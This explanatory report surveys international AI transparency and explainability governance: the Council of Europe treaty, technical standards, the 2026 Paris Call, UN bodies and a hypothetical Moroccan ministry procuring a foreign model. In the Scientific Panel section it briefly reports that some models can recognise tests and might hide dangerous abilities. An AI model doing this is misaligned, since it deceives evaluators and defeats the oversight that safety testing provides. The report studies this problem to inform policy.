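"Adequate" leaves countries almost as much discretion as the OECD's "appropriate". The main difference is that a country must account for its choices to the other members in a report within two years of joining and in later reports.

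The treaty has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. It would probably cover a benefit-fraud system like the Dutch SyRI, but it might not cover a similar system run by an intelligence service.

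Countries can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies directly or to take other measures that serve its purpose. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the treaty would add little for a borrower in Vienna who was refused a loan.

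By late October 2026 the treaty, the only binding agreement of this kind, had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. It was not yet in force, more than two years after the signing ceremony in Vilnius. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and because the EU is not a member state, its ratification does not count towards the three.

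The AI treaty's vague wording may be less of a weakness than it appears. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article named after the treaty, argues that abstract terms do not necessarily create weaker obligations, partly because countries must also act consistently with human rights law. The SyRI judgment supports this, because it rested on the European Convention on Human Rights, an older Council of Europe treaty whose wording is just as general. However, the Dutch court in that case could draw on decades of case law from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI treaty has no court of its own, so the strength of its obligations will depend largely on whether national judges are willing to interpret "adequate" strictly.

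### What technical standards add

Engineers cannot test whether information is "meaningful" without a more exact definition. The OECD recommendation asks governments to promote technical standards that interested parties write by consensus. Several bodies have produced standards or guidance on explanation.

In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published four principles of explainable AI. Its staff wrote them with outside researchers and invited public comments on a draft.

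| NIST's principle | What the system should do | What this means for a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Give a reason or evidence for its output | The refusal comes with some reason |
| Meaningful | Make the reason understandable to its intended reader | The applicant can follow the letter, and the clerk may get a different version |
| Explanation accuracy | Give a reason that correctly reflects how it produced the output | The letter blames missed payments only if they lowered her score |
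| Knowledge limits | Work only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when confident enough | The model declines to score a self-employed applicant if it has learned from too few of them |

The first principle is deliberately weak, because even a wrong or unintelligible reason satisfies it. Separating it from the other three makes it harder for a company to claim that a system is explainable just because it produces explanations. Researchers call the third principle faithfulness. It can conflict with the second, because an applicant may be unable to follow an exact account of a complicated model. NIST set no pass marks and cannot compel anyone to apply the principles.

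IEEE, an international association of engineers, tried to make transparency measurable with IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard that defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires roughly a good manual. At level 3, the system can explain its most recent action on request, and at level 4 it can also tell the user what it would do in a given situation.

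A bank could require level 4 when it buys a scoring system. Its clerks could then ask what the model would have decided if an applicant had missed no payments, and an inspector could easily check that this feature exists. Checking that its answers are right would take separate tests, such as running the model on the altered application.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts who often work for companies with an interest in the outcome. The committee has published documents on how to describe a system's transparency and on approaches to explainability. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. The certificate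 shows that the company has procedures for documenting and reviewing its systems, but not that a customer will get a useful explanation. ISO sells most of its standards, so customers may have to pay to read the requirements behind a certificate.

Legislators can give these documents more force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the European standards officially recognised for the purpose can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. It may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements. In practice, what it means for a bank to be able to "interpret" a model's output will therefore depend largely on technical committees. Most consumer groups, unlike large companies, cannot afford to send people to years of committee meetings.

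### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting resulted in a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which builds on earlier voluntary texts, including the Hiroshima process and the safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024.

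Six governments signed the declaration on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

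The 2026 declaration is more specific than some of its predecessors. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* dismissed a draft statement leaked before the 2025 summit as "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". In the 2026 declaration, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, even during training. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which system cards still lack.

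The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let an outsider test its models could argue that it is keeping this promise without changing anything.

The declaration sets no deadline for its commitments. It doesn't specify who will design the standard format, who decides which findings are sensitive, or what happens to a signatory that publishes nothing. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards established or recognised by national authorities, which means little in a country whose authorities have recognised none. Stanciuc adds that there are no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

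The declaration's signatories recognise that companies need transparent reporting lines that protect their internal researchers. This commitment is difficult to apply to OpenAI, which signed a month after announcing that it had dismissed three of its researchers. The declaration provides no forum for resolving its dispute with them.

Despite its absence, Google does sign some voluntary pledges. In early December it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted these ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI after a meeting with King Charles III. Because there are several pledges, a company can sign the ones that suit it and still appear committed to safety.

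### Is a voluntary agreement better than none?

Supporters of soft agreements can argue that they are quicker to reach. The OECD decided to set up an expert group in May 2018 and had agreed on principles a year later, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty still needs ratifications. A voluntary text can also change quickly as the technology develops, and governments that would never accept a binding rule may accept a principle.

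Non-binding texts can later become law. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the Council of Europe's treaty, as published by the Council of the European Union, repeats it almost word for word. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition. With a shared definition, companies and regulators don't have to argue in each country about whether a program counts as AI.

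Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary commitment that later became law. Developers first promised to write them in Seoul, and California later required large developers to do so. Nobody can know whether California would have passed such a law without the earlier promise, but legislators had existing frameworks to work from, and companies could hardly say that writing one was impossible.

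Reporting may also benefit companies internally. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, organisations that completed the G7 questionnaire said it had brought them internal benefits. This is plausible, because a company has to ask each team what it does before it can answer. But the evidence comes from participants in a voluntary scheme, who are likely to view it favourably.

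Critics reply that voluntary agreements put the least pressure on the companies that need it most. A careless developer can stay out without penalty, while a careful one signs and publishes more, which gives its rivals and critics material to use against it. A company can also cite its pledges when it asks legislators to wait. It is hard to prove how often this delays a law, and OpenAI has done the opposite at least once, when it asked California to strengthen its law after the Hugging Face incident.

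The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA helped to organise, calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026 that turns existing voluntary commitments into clear, verifiable limits with robust enforcement. The Paris Call, signed seven weeks before that deadline, contains no such limits. An enforceable agreement would also need the United States and China, which did not sign the Paris Call even though it is voluntary.

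## The United Nations and development forums

Sierra Leone was the only African country among the first nine governments to sign the Paris Call, and no African country belongs to the OECD or the G7. Nearly every government belongs to the United Nations (UN), so poorer countries have a say in what it publishes about AI. But the UN has few ways to enforce its texts, and many of its members depend on foreign AI systems they cannot examine.

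### What governments have promised

The oldest and most specific promise is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Under it, people should know when AI has informed a decision about them, and should be able to request "explanatory information" from the company or public body responsible. How much they get depends on the context, and governments may weigh explanation against privacy, safety and security.

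The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The first, which the United States drafted, encouraged governments to make systems that affect people's lives easier to understand, including by "providing notice and explanation". China led the second, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. That September, governments also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology in general.

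| Text | Words on openness | What the body behind it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation (2021) | "explanatory information" on request | Ask members to report on their progress and help them review their laws |
| General Assembly resolution (March 2024) | "notice and explanation" | Urge governments to act and set up new UN bodies |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" | Review progress, probably at a high-level meeting in 2027 |

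A judge might use these texts to interpret a national law, but none of them gives someone who has been refused a loan grounds to sue. The wording has also become vaguer. A ministry that promises explanatory information has to answer an applicant who asks for it, but if it promises only transparency, it could point to a strategy on its website instead.

The General Assembly's most practical step was to create two institutions. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that an August 2025 resolution set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue at which all governments can discuss it. The United Nations put the Compact's phrase about transparency on the Dialogue's agenda almost unchanged.

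### The Scientific Panel's report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. The panel's 40 members come from every region and wrote the report in about a month and a half.

Companies know far more than governments about whether AI systems are safe. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Independent assessors examine medicines and aircraft, but assurance about AI depends largely on developers' goodwill.

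Even if every test result were shared, a ministry would still have reason to doubt some of them, because the tests are becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one. Some models can also recognise a test, and might then hide a dangerous ability.

The Panel sees some promise in methods that examine a model's internal activity, such as a program that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. However, outsiders need the developer's permission to use these methods on a closed model. The Panel also wants developers to track how models behave after release, but notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage without exposing private data. Nobody can track most uses of a model that people download and run themselves.

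The Panel concludes that many systems that make decisions about people are not transparent or explainable enough, which makes it harder to hold developers and users legally accountable and harder for people whose rights have been violated to get a remedy. It gives no figures on how often this happens. It better supports its claim that few countries can address the problem. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most UN members depend on systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

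The report contains no recommendations. At the launch, a journalist asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, replied that this was a matter for governments. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work, according to a United Nations transcript. Leaving the matter to governments is reasonable if they take it up.

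Critics soon asked the Panel to be more open itself. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The report also includes no declarations of members' financial and other interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues say that these omissions are not evidence of improper influence. The Panel could easily correct them, and would then be in a better position to ask companies for similar disclosures.

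Tucker and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to answer. They find that the Panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though the Panel warns against relying on developers' own assessments. The Panel may often have had no better evidence, a problem it complained about itself, but it could still have marked which findings depended on these sources. Readers also cannot see where the members disagreed, because the report contains only what Ressa called the minimum that all of them accepted.

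### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. By transparency, he meant that every major AI company should publish how much carbon, water and land its systems use. He said that communities near data centres often bear the burden without the information they need. These disclosures would be valuable to a village that shares its water supply with a data centre, but they would not explain a model's decisions, such as why it refused a loan.

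Sasha Luccioni, who measures AI's environmental effects, told another session that the International Energy Agency struggles to collect even this information because its member governments don't have it.

That session dealt with human rights, transparency and oversight. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that a human overseer should be an identified person with the competence, time and independence to do the job and the power to change or stop the system, and must not be a rubber stamp. Türk also said that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. Guterres similarly argued that for people to trust AI, "those who build it must be accountable".

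Both men were describing trust that rests on testing and accountability, and most passengers do board aircraft without an explanation of how they fly. But a plane crash is hard to hide, while a family wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that a system made a mistake, so nobody investigates. Safety standards for such systems would have to include a way to find the people the systems harm.

The Dialogue could not produce a binding agreement. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, which has limited political weight because governments did not negotiate the text. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

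- AI holds great promise, but countries must weigh it against the risks.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines who benefits.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and especially protect children, at every stage.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Neither transparency nor explainability appears in this list, although one of the four thematic discussions covered transparency.

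In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three international lawyers are less sure about the third area. They compare the statements that governments submitted. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan's and Türkiye's did not mention human rights. The lawyers conclude that a human rights approach divides governments, and that universal access to the technology, together with the ability to govern it, is the only recurring theme on which the UN could obtain commitments.

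Leaving a subject out of a short statement is weak evidence of opposition to it, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is largely about human rights. But the lawyers' reading is a useful check on the co-chairs' summary, because a government that never had to approve the words "human rights" has committed itself to little. Their reading also suggests that a right to explanation will advance faster at the UN if its supporters present it as something a country needs to use AI well.

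Civil society groups welcomed the meeting but wanted more from it. A report by five coalitions, which BCSDN summarises, found gaps in how the Dialogue included marginalised groups and addressed human rights. Zachary Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law told the session on human rights that people wronged by AI decisions too often have no way to challenge those decisions. He wanted laws to specify who is accountable.

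The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Panel's first full report is also due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he wanted governments to be able to say in New York that their work was making AI safer, fairer and more accessible. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that goal.

### How the promises reach a ministry

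UN texts affect a citizen's dealings with a government office only when someone turns them into a law, a loan condition or a contract clause. Several organisations try to help with this.

UNESCO offers governments a readiness assessment in which local experts complete a long questionnaire about the country's laws, economy, education, culture and technology, and then recommend changes. Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* reports that UNESCO is carrying out these assessments in more than 80 countries. An assessment might reveal that a country has no law requiring officials to give reasons for an automated decision, but it would not show whether a particular system can supply those reasons. The Scientific Panel makes the related criticism that the usual measures of a country's capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions but miss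 whether people have gained the skills to govern AI.

The World Bank can influence what governments buy, because a government that borrows from it for a new computer system normally follows its procurement rules. Its standard contract for information systems lets the buyer require the supplier to deposit the source code with an independent agent, in case the supplier stops supporting the product. This works for ordinary software, but an AI model's code is of little use without the billions of numbers set during training. A local supplier that rents the model from a foreign developer doesn't have those numbers to deposit.

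The UN Development Programme has helped write safeguards for shared government systems such as digital identity and payments. The safeguards include transparency and a way to get redress, but they are voluntary unless a government writes them into its laws or contracts.

The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024 that encourages members to adopt their own policies and build skills, but leaves lawmaking to national parliaments. Lawyers Hub, an African legal organisation, launched an index in Geneva that tracks AI strategies, laws and institutions in every African state, so citizens can at least see which governments have acted.

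Other forums mainly let people meet and try out ideas. At an AI summit hosted by India in February 2026, Guterres said that AI's future could not be left to a few rich countries or billionaires, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how a group of researchers and campaigners made submissions to the Geneva Dialogue during and after that summit. The UN's long-running process on the information society (WSIS) also held its forum in Geneva in the week of the Dialogue.

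The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly UN meeting that is open to companies and campaigners and makes no binding decisions. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* reports that speakers at one session wanted governments, when buying AI systems, to favour those that respect human rights. A ministry can do this without a new law or treaty, provided it can tell which systems qualify.

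### A Moroccan ministry buys a foreign model

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Morocco's minister for digital transition and an AI researcher, told the Geneva session on human rights that a Moroccan government platform processes millions of administrative transactions a day, so the exact cause of a problem is very hard to find. When several AI agents each do part of the work, officials may not know which agent made a mistake. She proposed three obligations for public services: a record of which agent does what and when, a named person responsible wherever rights are at stake, and redress fast enough to keep up with the system.

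Suppose a Moroccan ministry buys a language model from abroad to check applications for help with school costs and to draft the decision letters. The limits on what the ministry could inspect would depend largely on how open the model is, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in its comparison of closed and open models.

| Can the ministry... | Model rented over the internet | Model downloaded to its own computers | Downloaded model with published training data |
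|---|---|---|---|
| test it on altered applications? | Yes, if the contract allows | Yes | Yes |
| examine the activity inside it? | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, with specialists | Yes, with specialists |
| check what it learned from? | No | No | Partly |
| keep applicants' data in the country? | Depends on the contract | Yes | Yes |
| go on using the same version? | Only while the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |

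Officials can test even a rented model by resubmitting a refused application with a change, such as a steadier income. But if the developer has updated the model since the decision, the result may mislead them because they would be testing the new version.

The ministry can also lose access to a rented model. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. During that time, the ministry could not have rerun a disputed decision made with either model, regardless of its contract. Downloading a model avoids this risk, but the ministry then needs its own computers and people who understand the model. El Fallah Seghrouchni said that very few lawyers or sociologists can follow what happens inside such systems, and that even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools to do so.

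Language is another difficulty. Arabic and Amazigh are Morocco's official languages, and officials also use French. The Panel reports that models perform well in only a few languages and that recent studies do not find the gap narrowing. It gives an example from Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A mistake in a letter about school costs would be less dangerous, but it could still send a parent to the wrong office or make her miss a deadline, and an official who doesn't read Amazigh would not notice it.

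An ordinary quality check could easily miss the problem as well. Suppose one letter in 20 is in Amazigh, and one in ten of those contains a serious mistake. If inspectors read 100 letters chosen at random, about five will be in Amazigh, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the inspectors will find no faulty Amazigh letters. If they read 100 letters in Amazigh, they should find about ten faulty ones. The ministry therefore has to test each language separately and pay people who read that language well to check the letters.

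The contract determines much of the rest. Before signing, the ministry would need the supplier to agree to at least these terms:

- The ministry may run its own tests and publish the results.
- The supplier announces updates in advance and keeps the old version available until the time for appeals has passed.
- The ministry keeps a record of every application, output and model version.
- Auditors and courts may see confidential documents about the model.
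- The ministry may tell applicants which facts counted against them, even if the supplier considers this a trade secret.

A large supplier may refuse a small customer some of these terms. A Moroccan company that resells a foreign model may be unable to offer them because it doesn't have such rights itself. Dutch cities, which are far richer, also struggle to describe the algorithms they buy.

The ministry could avoid most of these problems by using the model for less. If officials decide applications with a short points table, they can print the table in both official languages and show each parent how her points add up. The foreign model could help draft the letter, and a person who reads the language could check it. The parent would then have a faithful explanation even though nobody in the ministry understood the model.

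### Do transparency rules help poorer countries?

Supporters of strong rules argue that poorer countries need them most. Global Partners Digital describes people in these countries as among the most exposed to harm from AI, although they have had the least influence over the rules. A legal duty to disclose can give a ministry information it could not get by bargaining. Once information is public, other countries can use it too, so a Moroccan official can read what a developer publishes for regulators in Brussels or California. But that material will seldom include test results in Amazigh, because those regulators have no reason to ask for them.

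Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a research centre on communication law in Delhi, asked the Geneva session how people can prove harm without access to the model. She suggested that companies might have to show that their systems did not cause the harm. This would help a claimant who cannot afford an expert. But a judge would still have to assess the company's evidence, and Kakkar said courts will need independent experts to do so.

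The case against such rules is that they take time and money that poorer countries lack. A disclosure report that takes 30 working days would use nearly 3 per cent of a five-person company's working year, but a negligible share of a large developer's. A strict rule could therefore protect foreign companies from local competition. If every country wrote a different rule, some suppliers might also choose not to serve small markets.

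These costs are a reason to write the rules carefully. Lawmakers can apply the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as California does, and to public bodies that use AI for important decisions. A start-up that adapts an open model to advise farmers doesn't need to produce the same documents as the company that built the model. Countries can also accept each other's reports instead of creating new forms.

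Critics are right that disclosure does not redistribute computing power. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. A country that depends on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose control over its standards and safeguards, and good documentation would not restore that control. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from a think tank of developing countries, therefore called for financing and measurable progress. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in poorer countries' capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. He wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills,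 data and affordable computing.

Some of that money could pay for shared testing. About twenty other countries use Arabic as an official language, so Morocco could share the cost of testing a model in Arabic with many of their governments. For Amazigh, it would have few partners apart from Algeria, and without outside money the two countries might have to pay for most of the testing themselves.
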